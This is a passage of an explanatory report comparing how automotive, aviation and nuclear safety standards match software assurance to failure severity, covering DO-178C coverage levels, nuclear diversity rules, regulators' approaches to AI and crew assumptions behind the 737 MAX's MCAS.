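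More structure could make teams agree on a level without making that level correct. If a rule set gives 99% as the share of drivers who can overpower a certain torque and the true share is 85%, every team that follows it will choose the same wrong level. Testing drivers would address this directly, at least for controllability. ISO's *Road vehicles* guidelines on steer-by-wire systems, which in normal use have no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, serve as a reference for such tests. They cover only manual driving, not automated steering, and exclude drivers who misuse a system by taking their hands off the wheel.

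### The third edition

ISO is revising the standard. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the new Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, as a working draft that began in October 2024. Part 3's title changes from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". ISO also lists a working draft of Part 9, which covers decomposition and the analysis of shared causes.

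In January 2024, the testing company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* that the third edition would be published in 2027. UL expected it to keep the existing software requirements, adapt them further for machine learning and add guidance on training data, in line with ISO/PAS 8800, a separate document on AI in road vehicles. UL also listed predictive maintenance and fail-operational design among the new topics. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, which matters for automated cars because there may be no driver ready to take over.

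## How does aviation match software rigour to the severity of a failure?

Aviation regulators classify each possible failure of an aircraft system by how severe its effects would be, and permit a lower probability for more severe classes. Manufacturers calculate whether hardware faults will stay under the limit. No such calculation exists for software mistakes, so the classification determines a design assurance level (DAL), from E (least strict) to A (strictest), which sets how much work developers must do to find those mistakes.

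### The severity scale

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the severity scale for airliners in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and its European counterpart uses matching terms.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Passengers lose their entertainment screens | No limit |
| Minor | The crew has slightly more work | About 10⁻³ or less |
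| Major | Safety margins fall significantly, and there may be injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | The crew may be too overloaded to cope, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more people die, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

A single fault, however unlikely, must also not cause a catastrophic failure. A part that fails once in a trillion hours still needs a backup if its failure alone would bring down the aircraft. The FAA makes an exception only if any experienced engineer would conclude that the fault could not happen, and it does not accept a probability as proof.

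A backup is of little use if it has already failed unnoticed. Where manufacturers can't design out such hidden faults, the FAA suggests checking often enough that the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks stays below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in a million hours would need a check at least every 1,000 hours.

Unlike ISO 26262, the aviation scale does not score exposure and controllability separately, but it accounts for both indirectly. The definition of severity includes the crew's ability to cope. Exposure affects how the FAA treats a system such as cargo-hold fire protection, which is needed only if there is a fire. The FAA applies the criteria for a major failure to the loss of such a system, even though an uncontrolled fire could destroy the aircraft. It also requires a failure that matters only during landing to meet its limit for the landing, so analysts may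 not average the risk over a long flight.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ an hour dates from the certification of Concorde. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they allowed 10⁻⁷ an hour for all system failures combined. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ an hour for each.

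In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, derives the 10⁻⁹ figure another way. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. With 100 possible catastrophic failures, each needs a rate of about 10⁻⁹ an hour if none is to happen in the fleet's lifetime. But Rushby notes that manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. If 1,000 aircraft flew the same hours and each of the 100 failures occurred at that rate, about ten catastrophes would be expected. The FAA keeps the figure because the resulting safety record has been acceptable, and says the figure is not a target for the accident rate.

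### From a function to an item

Two guides from the engineering society SAE connect this scale to the design of a particular aircraft. ARP4761 covers the safety analysis, and ARP4754B covers the development process that uses its results.

Engineers begin by listing what the aircraft must do, such as show the pilots its pitch angle. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped, gave wrong results or acted when it shouldn't. Rushby points out that wrong or unintended behaviour is often worse than losing the function, since pilots know not to rely on a blank display. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative analysis for an autonomous aircraft. A wrong pitch angle is catastrophic, a wrong latitude is hazardous, and a failure to detect the runway is major, so the three functions need levels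 A, B and C respectively.

The engineers then pass each level down to the items that perform the function, which may be computers, circuits or programs. If one program is the only source of the pitch angle, that program needs Level A. Developers follow DO-178C for software and a companion document, DO-254, for complex electronics. At this point, safety analysis largely gives way to checking whether each item correctly implements its requirements.

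### What DO-178C requires

RTCA, a US standards body, published DO-178C in December 2011. The first version appeared in 1982, and DO-178B, which much of the research discusses, dates from 1992. Where IEC 61508 rates particular techniques, DO-178C mostly lists objectives and leaves developers to decide how to meet them. A developer must meet every objective for the software's level, and for some of them, someone other than the author must do the checking. Rapita Systems, which sells test tools for avionics software, gives these counts:

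| Level | Worst failure the software could cause | Objectives | Objectives needing independent checks | Code coverage required from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

The biggest step is from D to C. At Level D, developers write high-level requirements and test the finished program against them, but the objectives for detailed requirements and source code do not apply. For this reason, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) argue in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that even a neural network could meet Level D. The step from B to A adds only two objectives, but 12 more objectives need independent checks. The permitted probability of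 the corresponding failures falls by a factor of 100 at the same step, but nobody has shown that the extra checks reduce software failures by nearly that much.

Much of the work above Level D concerns traceability. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests that check that code and the results of those tests, so that they can find requirements that have not been implemented. They must also be able to trace any piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes code that no requirement calls for.

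### Structural coverage in four lines

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose that a program controls the spoilers, the panels on the wing that open after landing to help the aircraft stop:

```
spoilers = CLOSED
if (weight_on_wheels or wheels_spinning) and throttles_idle:
    spoilers = OPEN
send(spoilers)
```

Level C requires statement coverage, which means the tests must run every line. One test with weight on the wheels and the throttles at idle does this. Level B requires decision coverage, so the `if` must also come out false at least once. A second test, with no weight on the wheels and the wheels not spinning, is enough. But both tests would pass even if the programmer had left out `throttles_idle`, an error that could let the spoilers open during take-off.

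Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Here that takes four tests:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Throttles idle | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Open |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Closed |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Open |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Closed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, 2 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and 1 and 4 only in the throttles. Test 4 catches the missing throttle check. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

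Developers must derive the tests from the requirements and then measure their coverage of the code. Rushby argues that this does more than make testing thorough. Tests based on vague requirements will not reach every branch, so developers must write requirements nearly as detailed as the code. Any code the tests still can't reach may be left over or unintended. In an earlier talk, *Scientific Certification* (2006), he warned that automatically generated tests can achieve full MC/DC and still be very poor at finding errors.

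MC/DC also does not show whether the requirement is right. Suppose the aircraft touches down lightly on a flooded runway and the wheels skid without turning. The sensors detect no weight and no spin, as in test 2, so the program keeps the spoilers closed when the pilots need them. The program passed that test because the requirement called for closed spoilers.

### Why software has no failure rate

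Suppose two computers calculate the pitch angle, and each has a hardware fault on average once in 50,000 hours. If the faults are independent, the chance that both computers fail during a one-hour flight is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit for a catastrophic failure. But if both run the same program, they share its mistakes, which the calculation leaves out.

Aviation deliberately sets no numerical failure limit for software, since systematic failures have no usable rate. The FAA provides its probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", and relies on the rigour of development to deal with mistakes in requirements, design and code. A manufacturer therefore meets a numerical limit for the hardware and a set of objectives for the software. IEC 61508, by contrast, lets engineers who follow it claim that functions that run on software meet its numerical target.

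DO-178C therefore does not prove a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, although people often say it does. The table of levels from Rapita Systems, for example, gives "≤ 1x10-9" as the failure rate for Level A. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites aviation as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical limits for highly complex systems, and proposes a similar scheme for AI. Aviation sets such a limit for each catastrophic failure, but neither DO-178C nor the level it gives a program verifies that the software meets it.

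One contributor to the System Safety Mailing List (2024) objected that if engineers specify a failure rate of zero for software, it can never be the cause of an accident, and the zero becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. The criticism of the arithmetic is fair, because leaving software out of the sum of failure rates has the same effect as entering zero. But investigators can still blame software after an accident, and have done so after several incidents.

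Rushby calls the gap between the two kinds of evidence a conundrum, because DO-178C asks for more evidence of correctness where the aircraft needs a lower rate of failure. The answer he favours comes from earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. It treats the work behind a level as evidence that the program is perfect, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Nobody can be sure of that, but an assessor can reasonably think it more probable for Level A software than for Level B. In simplified form:

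P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, given that it is imperfect)

Rushby says aircraft certification in effect assumes imperfect software will fail, and so sets the last term to 1. The chance that a Level A program is imperfect would then have to be about one in a billion, and he doubts that DO-178B achieves this. By 2011, software had been involved in one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents, and those programs had flown far less than a billion hours. He suggested the real failure rate might be 10⁻⁷ an hour or worse. At that rate, if the extensive testing of complete aircraft systems shows that imperfect software fails less than 1 time in 1,000, the chance of imperfection for Level A is about 1 in 10,000.

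These figures are rough guesses, and Rushby's sketch glosses over the difference between failures per hour and failures per demand. Most of the failures they are based on were also not catastrophic. Still, the figures do not support inferring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from a Level A certificate.

### Has certified software ever brought down an airliner?

The usual evidence that DO-178C works is that certified software has never caused the loss of an airliner. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) states the claim more carefully, reporting that no loss of an aircraft in passenger service had been ascribed to software failure, with more than 22,000 certified jets in service. Levy and Perl made a similar claim in 2026.

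The claim leaves out accidents and near misses in which the aircraft survived. In 2005, a Boeing 777 north-west of Perth, Australia, made manoeuvres that its pilots had not commanded, after a fault in the unit that supplies speed and motion data. The pilots disengaged the autopilot and landed normally, and according to Aviation Today (2010), the FAA issued an emergency directive for all 777 operators to install upgraded software. Some versions of the claim are even weaker. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* says that no accident has been "solely attributed to software", but most accidents have several causes, so few could be attributed solely to any one of them.

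The claim also covers only failures. In the FAA's terms, a component fails when it no longer works as intended, while a mistake in a requirement is an error. Software that correctly carries out a bad requirement has therefore not failed. Daniels cites the Lufthansa A320 that ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw, where the software met its requirements but the requirements had not allowed for the situation. Most of the computer-related incidents in the compendium he consulted were of this kind. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 can also be left out of the count, because the software that repeatedly pushed the nose down was acting as specified on false sensor data.

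Rushby reaches a similar conclusion from incident reports and anecdotal evidence, which attribute essentially all failures of flight software to bad requirements and none to programming errors. The record therefore supports the narrower claim that developers who follow DO-178B rarely let a dangerous coding mistake into service. It provides little evidence about whether they were given the right requirements, which passengers' safety also depends on.

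It is also hard to tell how much of the good record is due to DO-178B. Rushby lists other possible reasons, including thorough accident investigations, slow changes in aircraft design and a small number of experienced suppliers that Boeing and Airbus supervise closely. He worries that outsourcing is weakening some of these. However, counting only losses ignores the accidents that software prevents. Rushby credits software-based terrain warnings with largely eliminating crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had caused half of all aviation deaths.

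The evidence for the grading is weaker than the evidence for the process as a whole. Daniels found no public data on the defect rate at Level A, or on whether the five levels differ. He quotes one analysis of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, which found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. He proposed an experiment in which one team would check existing open-source software to Level D, while another checked it to Level C and then did the extra work for B and A. Counting the defects found at each stage would show what the extra effort achieves. Until someone does this, companies that want to cut costs can't tell which objectives are safe to drop.

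### Lowering an item's level through architecture

Because Level A work is expensive, designers try to arrange the aircraft so that fewer items need it. DO-178C covers partitioning, dissimilar versions of a program, and safety monitoring, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014).

Partitioning keeps functions that share a computer from interfering with each other. Without it, a mistake in the cabin lighting program could corrupt the flight controls, so both programs would need the higher assurance level. Partitioning lets the lighting program stay at its own level, but the operating system that separates the two must meet the level required for the flight controls.

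Dissimilar versions are programs that different teams write for the same job, much like the two controllers in ASIL decomposition. They do not help if the teams work from the same bad requirement, and according to Rushby, nearly all the known failures begin with bad requirements.

A monitor checks another item's output and shuts the item off if the output becomes dangerous. For example, an autopilot that could crash the aircraft by pushing the nose down near the ground needs Level A by itself. If a simple, separate monitor disconnects it whenever a command exceeds a safe limit, a mistake in the autopilot leads to a disconnection, which the pilots can usually handle. The monitor then needs Level A, and the autopilot can have a lower level because it no longer has the authority to cause the crash alone. Rushby recommends that monitors check the aircraft's safety requirements directly, since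 a monitor built from the autopilot's own requirements would share their mistakes.

A monitor turns a wrong action into no action, so it only helps if losing the function is much less serious than having it misbehave. This is true of most autopilots but not of flight controls that pilots cannot fly the aircraft without. A monitor can also raise a false alarm and shut off a function that was working.

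Like ASIL decomposition, all these arrangements depend on independence. If a manufacturer can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure. An autopilot and a monitor that share a sensor could therefore break the rule against single failures, however low the calculated probability of failure.

The FAA describes three studies that look for such links. The first examines each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, the second considers outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and the third looks for shared causes such as a specification or maintenance error. Some links are hard to find. In the FAA's example, an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal can prevent the monitor from detecting the fault it is meant to detect.

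## Why do nuclear regulators limit what they will trust to software?

A reactor's protection system has several channels that do the same job, so it still works if one fails. But if the channels run identical software, they all have the same bugs, as do two flight computers that run one program. Nuclear regulators have been less willing than aviation regulators to accept careful development as a sufficient safeguard against this problem. For the most important functions, they have usually wanted a second means of protection that does not depend on the same software.

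### How a function gets its category

IEC 61226 sorts a nuclear plant's functions into categories by their importance to safety. The category determines the class of the equipment that performs the function, and the class determines the design criteria, according to IEC (2020). Category A functions, such as automatic reactor shutdown, play the main part in preventing a fault from having unacceptable consequences. Category B functions complement them, and category C functions play an indirect part. Developers follow IEC 60880 for category A software and IEC 62138 for B and C.

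The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has three safety classes on similar lines, with class 1 the highest. American rules mainly distinguish "safety-related" equipment from everything else. Equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it in an accident to contain the reactor's coolant, shut the reactor down or limit the release of radioactive material.

In all these schemes, the grade depends on the function's role in the plant's response to a fault, whereas a SIL depends on the gap between the estimated risk and the tolerable risk. In the earlier pressure vessel example, a more reliable relief valve lowered the SIL that the trip needed, but a more reliable valve in a nuclear plant would not move reactor shutdown out of category A.

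Designers must then follow fixed rules whatever the probabilities. The best known is the single-failure criterion, under which no single failure may stop a safety function. Regulators from Canada, Britain and the US point out in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that the main American standard for reactor safety systems, IEEE 603, rests on this criterion and is not considered a functional safety standard. IEC 61513, by contrast, derives from IEC 61508. Probability still has some role, since an IEC technical report covers the use of probabilistic assessment to classify functions.

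### One mistake in every channel

Suppose a protection system has four channels, any two of which can shut down the reactor. If each channel has a random fault on 1 demand in 1,000, the system fails only when at least three channels are faulty together, which happens on about 4 demands in a billion. Now suppose all four channels run the same program, which gives the wrong answer in a rare condition present on 1 demand in 10,000. The system then fails about 25,000 times as often.

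The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried about common-cause failure before reactors had software, and in 1969 its predecessor asked manufacturers to check their designs for it. With analogue equipment, the NRC could usually assume a slow cause, such as corrosion or premature wear, which leaves time to find the problem. But a software mistake may give no warning. In 1994, the operators of the Turkey Point plant in Florida reported a software error that could have made the system ignore a real emergency signal that arrived 15 seconds or more after certain tests began.

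In its *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), the NRC explains that, apart from a few relatively simple designs, nobody can fully test a digital system or know all the ways it can fail. Channels can fail together because they run identical software, share the same requirements, or interact in ways the designers missed. A shared mistake can trigger a safety system when nothing is wrong or disable it when it is needed.

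### What the NRC required in 1993

The NRC's commissioners adopted a policy on these failures in July 1993, and the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* sets out its four points:

- The applicant must assess whether the plant has enough different layers of protection to withstand a common-cause failure.
- For every event in the plant's safety analysis, the applicant must assume that such a failure happens at the same time and show that the plant copes.
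- If the failure could disable a safety function, there must be a "diverse means" of doing the same job or a different one, and the applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it.
- The control room must have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions that are independent of the computer system.

The policy required applicants to assume the software would fail instead of estimating how likely failure was. No amount of testing or review excused them from analyzing what would happen if it did.

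The commissioners could have been stricter in two respects. They classed these failures as beyond the events a plant is designed for, so applicants could analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of the usual pessimistic ones. They also allowed backup equipment below full safety grade if it was good enough for the job.

Aviation regulators made a different choice. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a review by an expert committee, notes that DO-178B did not require different versions of a program. The FAA considered the benefit of such versions hard to measure, so it usually counted them as extra protection beyond the required level. The committee thought the nuclear position credible and recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keep it.

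### Do different programmers make different mistakes?

An obvious way to get a diverse backup is to have a second team write another program for the same job. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs would fail independently. Their full results appeared in 1986.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another version that had undergone several million tests.

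The individual programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. But failures coincided substantially more often than independent failures would, and on some inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

The National Research Council committee describes one group of failures in programs that had to calculate the angle formed by three points. Eight programmers made mistakes that caused failures when the points lay on a straight line. Five of them mishandled or forgot one or both of the special cases, in which the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. One used an inaccurate algorithm, one ran into rounding errors, and one apparently mistyped an array index. These mistakes had little in common, but they all caused failures on the same inputs.

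The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience. Knight and Leveson also counted a failure whenever any of 241 results was wrong, although only the launch decision would matter in use. Supporters of multiple versions criticised the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. However, the committee cites three other studies that also rejected independence. It also gives an example from commercial software. In 1990, a mathematician found that a widely used mathematics package gave −4/3 for an integral whose value is 4/3. Three other packages, which separate developers had written in different languages, gave the same wrong answer.

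A second version can still be useful. But as with the water heater's cut-out and relief valve, even a small overlap between the two versions' failures removes most of the benefit, and nobody can know the overlap in advance. To measure it, an assessor would have to find the mistakes in both programs, and the developers could then fix them.

The NRC's guidelines in 1996 were more lenient than this evidence supported. They assumed that two digital systems were diverse enough if they came from different vendors, even if both did the same job. The committee disagreed, and it also rejected different programming languages or design teams as proof of independence. It favoured giving the second system a different function. For example, one system might shut the reactor down when the pressure gets too high and the other when the temperature does. Because the two systems then have different requirements,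 a mistake in one set need not appear in the other.

### How the NRC relaxed the rule

NRC staff apply the policy through review guidance known as BTP 7-19. Applicants do not have to follow it, but they must identify where their design departs from it and justify the alternative. The table shows how the conditions have changed:

| Version | When an applicant can do without a diverse backup |
|---|---|
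| 1993 policy | The failure could not disable a safety function |
| BTP 7-19 Revision 8, January 2021 | Also if the system matters little to safety, or if it is of low importance and a qualitative assessment finds the failure unlikely enough |
| 2023 policy, followed by Revision 9 in May 2024 | Also, for the most important systems, if the failure would add little risk or if other measures adequately prevent or limit it |

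In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), the NRC's executive director asked the commissioners for the latest policy change, arguing that digital design and risk analysis had matured. The commissioners approved it, with edits, in May 2023.

The new policy still gives applicants little credit for claiming that their software is unlikely to fail. Dorman wrote that there was not enough experience to quantify the probability of these failures with confidence. For the most important systems, staff would therefore not approve a quantitative argument that better design techniques lower that probability. He expected applicants to assume a pessimistic probability instead and calculate how much this would raise the risk of reactor core damage.

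If a digital system is needed only in an accident expected once in 10 million years, its software could add no more than one core-damage accident per 10 million years even if it always failed, so the plant may not need a backup. The same calculation would not justify omitting the backup for a system needed every year. The applicant can avoid the backup by showing that a software failure would matter little, which is easier to support than a claim that the software will not fail.

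The commissioners allowed more flexibility on manual controls than their staff had supported. The industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had asked for a risk-based approach there too, but Dorman had called this impractical because operators without independent controls could not act if the digital system failed. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* now lets applicants propose a different approach if the plant's design offers a comparable level of safety.

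### Britain's two-part case and Sizewell B

British regulators accept numerical reliability claims for software, but they limit them. Inspectors have started from about 1 failure in 10 demands for complex technology and have accepted a better figure only with a robust justification. They have regarded 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the best that anyone can justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system. That figure is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and IEC 61508 accepts claims up to ten times better for a single system.

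The justification has two parts, which the industry calls legs. EDF Energy (2024), which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, describes the first, "production excellence", as an assessment of the manufacturer's processes based on IEC 61508. The second is a set of independent confidence-building measures, which the plant's operator or its agent carries out for the particular application. These can include analysis of the code, commissioning tests, a review of the development tools, and statistical tests on randomly generated inputs. A lower claimed failure rate requires more statistical tests.

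A good process can still produce a bad program, and tests may miss an input that causes a failure, so each compensates for a weakness in the other. But they can still share a flaw if both rely on the same wrong specification.

Designers cannot avoid these demands by moving the logic from a program to a programmable chip. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors in *Computer Based Safety Systems* to treat such chips the same way as software.

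Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in England, was a major test of this approach. Its computer-based primary protection system has four channels and acts when any two agree. The government told Parliament in Hansard (1989) that this system would protect against all faults, while a non-computerised secondary system would protect against the "less unlikely" ones. A minister later said in Hansard's *Sizewell B* that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to using the primary system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

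A rough calculation shows why the secondary system could be limited to the more likely faults. Suppose the computer system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, the British limit, and the operator will tolerate one accident in 10 million years from any one kind of fault. A fault that arises once in 10,000 years would cause an accident once in 100 million years, so the computer system alone is enough. A fault that arises every year would cause an accident once in 10,000 years, so a second system is essential, and it may fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 of the demands that the computer system fails on.

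Westinghouse supplied the primary system's software, and Nuclear Electric ran its own extensive reviews. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes one of them, which examined the finished code without running it. The analysts used MALPAS, a tool that can help prove that a program matches its specification. Nuclear Electric engineers also worked to show that the contents of the memory chips were equivalent to the source code, since a fault in the tools that translated the code could invalidate the rest of the analysis. The engineering company Atkins has since planned a larger MALPAS proof for the Hinkley Point C reactors, according to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*.

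The separate system also lets regulators accept imperfect evidence about the main one. The developer of one proposed reactor design found significant shortfalls in the production excellence of the FirmSys computer platform against the expectations for the highest safety class. ONR accepted the developer's programme of work to address them, and judged that the secondary protection system, which uses a hardware-based platform, was different enough from the primary.

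### What the caution costs

Digital systems are generally more reliable than the equipment they replace, as Dorman acknowledged, and they can check themselves for hardware faults. Rules that delay them reduce safety and cost money, because plants keep ageing analogue equipment for longer and have to find parts for it. The US Department of Energy's Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program lists slow licensing and the possibility of software common-cause failure among the barriers to digital upgrades.

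Backups and added checks can also cause problems. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, argues that diversity necessarily adds complexity and is sometimes not the most appropriate protection. A second system that can act by itself can also act by mistake. In a 1990 experiment by Leveson and others, the checks that programmers added to their own software introduced more errors than they found.

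One critic, whose statement is in the NRC's files, compared the diversity requirement to hanging an elevator from a steel cable and a backup Manila rope. The critic argued that the second-best option will usually be less reliable, so a regulator who requires it gives up known reliability for protection against a hypothetical failure. This objection is fair when a plant replaces one of two good channels with a worse one. It is weaker against the 1993 policy, which lets plants keep all their main channels and add a lower-grade backup. The backup does not make the main channels less reliable, although plants still have to maintain it.

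Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, use past accidents and incidents from several fields to show that common mode software failure is a real risk, but they found no preferred way of protecting against it. Nobody seems to have measured how many nuclear accidents regulators' caution has prevented or how many failures of old equipment it has prolonged.

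The case for caution looks strongest for functions such as reactor shutdown, where a mistake could be disastrous and a fairly simple backup can put the plant in a safe state. It is weaker for systems whose failure would hardly change the plant's overall risk, and the 2023 policy relaxes requirements mainly for those systems. But the policy depends on good risk models, and software is hard to represent in them. British risk analysts told ONR's researchers that they lacked guidance on realistic failure figures for software, and pessimistic figures can make software falsely appear to be the main source of risk.

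### How regulators approach AI

The Canadian, British and American regulators' joint paper is not binding guidance, and approval by one of them would not commit the others. It sorts AI systems by two questions, how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the system has. For autonomy, the regulators use the four levels in the NRC's AI strategic plan: insight, where AI assists a human decision; collaboration, where it augments one; operation, where it decides under human supervision; and full autonomy, where people have little or no part. They combine these into a chart with four regions:

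| | Insight or collaboration | Operation or full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | People must check the output thoroughly before using it, for example when AI helps to design a safety system | The AI must work properly, or a more robust system must limit the damage, for example when AI optimises a protection algorithm |
| Failure has little or no effect | Developers may have more flexibility | Operators must keep the AI maintained, since people have less time to correct faults |

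Unlike the older categories, this chart separates authority from consequence. But it does not specify how much evidence each region needs, and the regulators do not claim that it can quantify the risk.

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, which makes it hard to rely on one "with any level of integrity". They add that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance. They suggest a solution similar to the one at Sizewell B. Conventional systems can restrict the AI's inputs and outputs, so that the operator relies on the overall design rather than on the AI. If every output the limits allow is safe, an unexpected failure of the AI matters much less. Where a failure would be very serious and no conventional system could prevent the consequences, the regulators think AI would be very hard to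 justify.

Nuclear regulators are more open to AI where failure is tolerable and the benefit is clear. For example, a robot working inside a sealed glove box might slightly raise the risk of damage to the box while sparing workers a dose of radiation.

The NRC held a workshop in September 2024 to prepare for safety reviews of future AI applications (*Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*), and the IAEA has published a technical report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two proposals from 2025 that adapt risk management practices from nuclear power and aviation to the most advanced general-purpose AI.

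The joint paper also gives an example that is awkward for any scheme that grades a system by its role. Suppose an operator uses AI to decide which turbine maintenance jobs to skip. If the AI cuts too much maintenance, the turbine will trip more often, and some of those trips will shut down the reactor. The AI would then place extra demands on the protection system without being connected to it. Yet it might seem to belong among the systems whose failure hardly matters, because the turbine is not part of the reactor's protection.

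## Does a human who can override the system lower the level it needs?

In cars, aircraft and process plants, engineers accept a lower assurance level for a system if they expect someone to notice its failures and correct them. The person then counts as a safeguard and supplies some of the risk reduction that the machine would otherwise have to provide. Engineers credit a relief valve as a safeguard because it is designed, inspected and maintained for that job, but analysts have often just assumed that a person will react in time. Boeing assumed this about pilots when it designed the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed.

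### How much credit a person gets

ISO 26262 explicitly accounts for human control through its controllability rating, which lowers the ASIL by one level if at least 90% of people can avoid the harm and by two if at least 99% can. In aviation, an expected crew response can lower a failure's severity class from hazardous to major, which raises its permitted probability by a factor of 100.

In a process plant, analysts can count an operator's response to an alarm as another layer of protection. The trip on the pressure vessel in the IEC 61508 example was allowed to fail on 2 demands in 1,000. Suppose an alarm gives the operator time to shut off the feed, and the analysts assume the operator fails to do so 1 time in 10. The trip may now fail on 20 demands in 1,000, so it needs only SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. In both the car and the plant, a person who succeeds nine times out of ten lowers the required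 level by one.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is by Braband, of the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They expect that an AI assistance system will normally need no SIL if a human can always override it, whereas an autonomous driving system needs one because it can cause accidents. They still want a hazard analysis in every case. Whether an assistance system needs a SIL then depends on what "can always override" means, since a person with a working override may not notice the problem or may understand it too late.

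### The steering example without a driver

In the earlier steering example, a torque cap that at least 99% of drivers could overpower lowered the hazard to C1 and ASIL B. If the carmaker removes the driver and changes nothing else, the cap no longer lowers the level because nobody can overpower the motor, so C1 becomes C3 and the level rises by two, to ASIL D.

Without a driver, the machine has to make up for the faults the driver would have corrected. Suppose the steering fault happens once in 10 million hours and 1 driver in 100 fails to correct it, which gives one crash in a billion hours. With no driver, the fault must happen only once in a billion hours to keep the same crash rate. The system's developers must also meet the stricter ASIL D requirements for development and testing.

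Becker and colleagues' ratings for lane-centring steering showed that a driver who is present but inattentive can have the same effect on the level.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that the engines would push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it acted without any command from the pilots.

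In late 2012, Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation of the first crash, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at the time. Boeing's pilots tested unwanted stabiliser movements in a simulator, and the company classed the failure as major.

That class depended on several assumptions about the crew. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, lists them. Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately relieve the force on the control column with the trim switches, which move the stabiliser back, and would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing told the investigators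 that it used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. KNKT adds that Boeing expected a response within three seconds.

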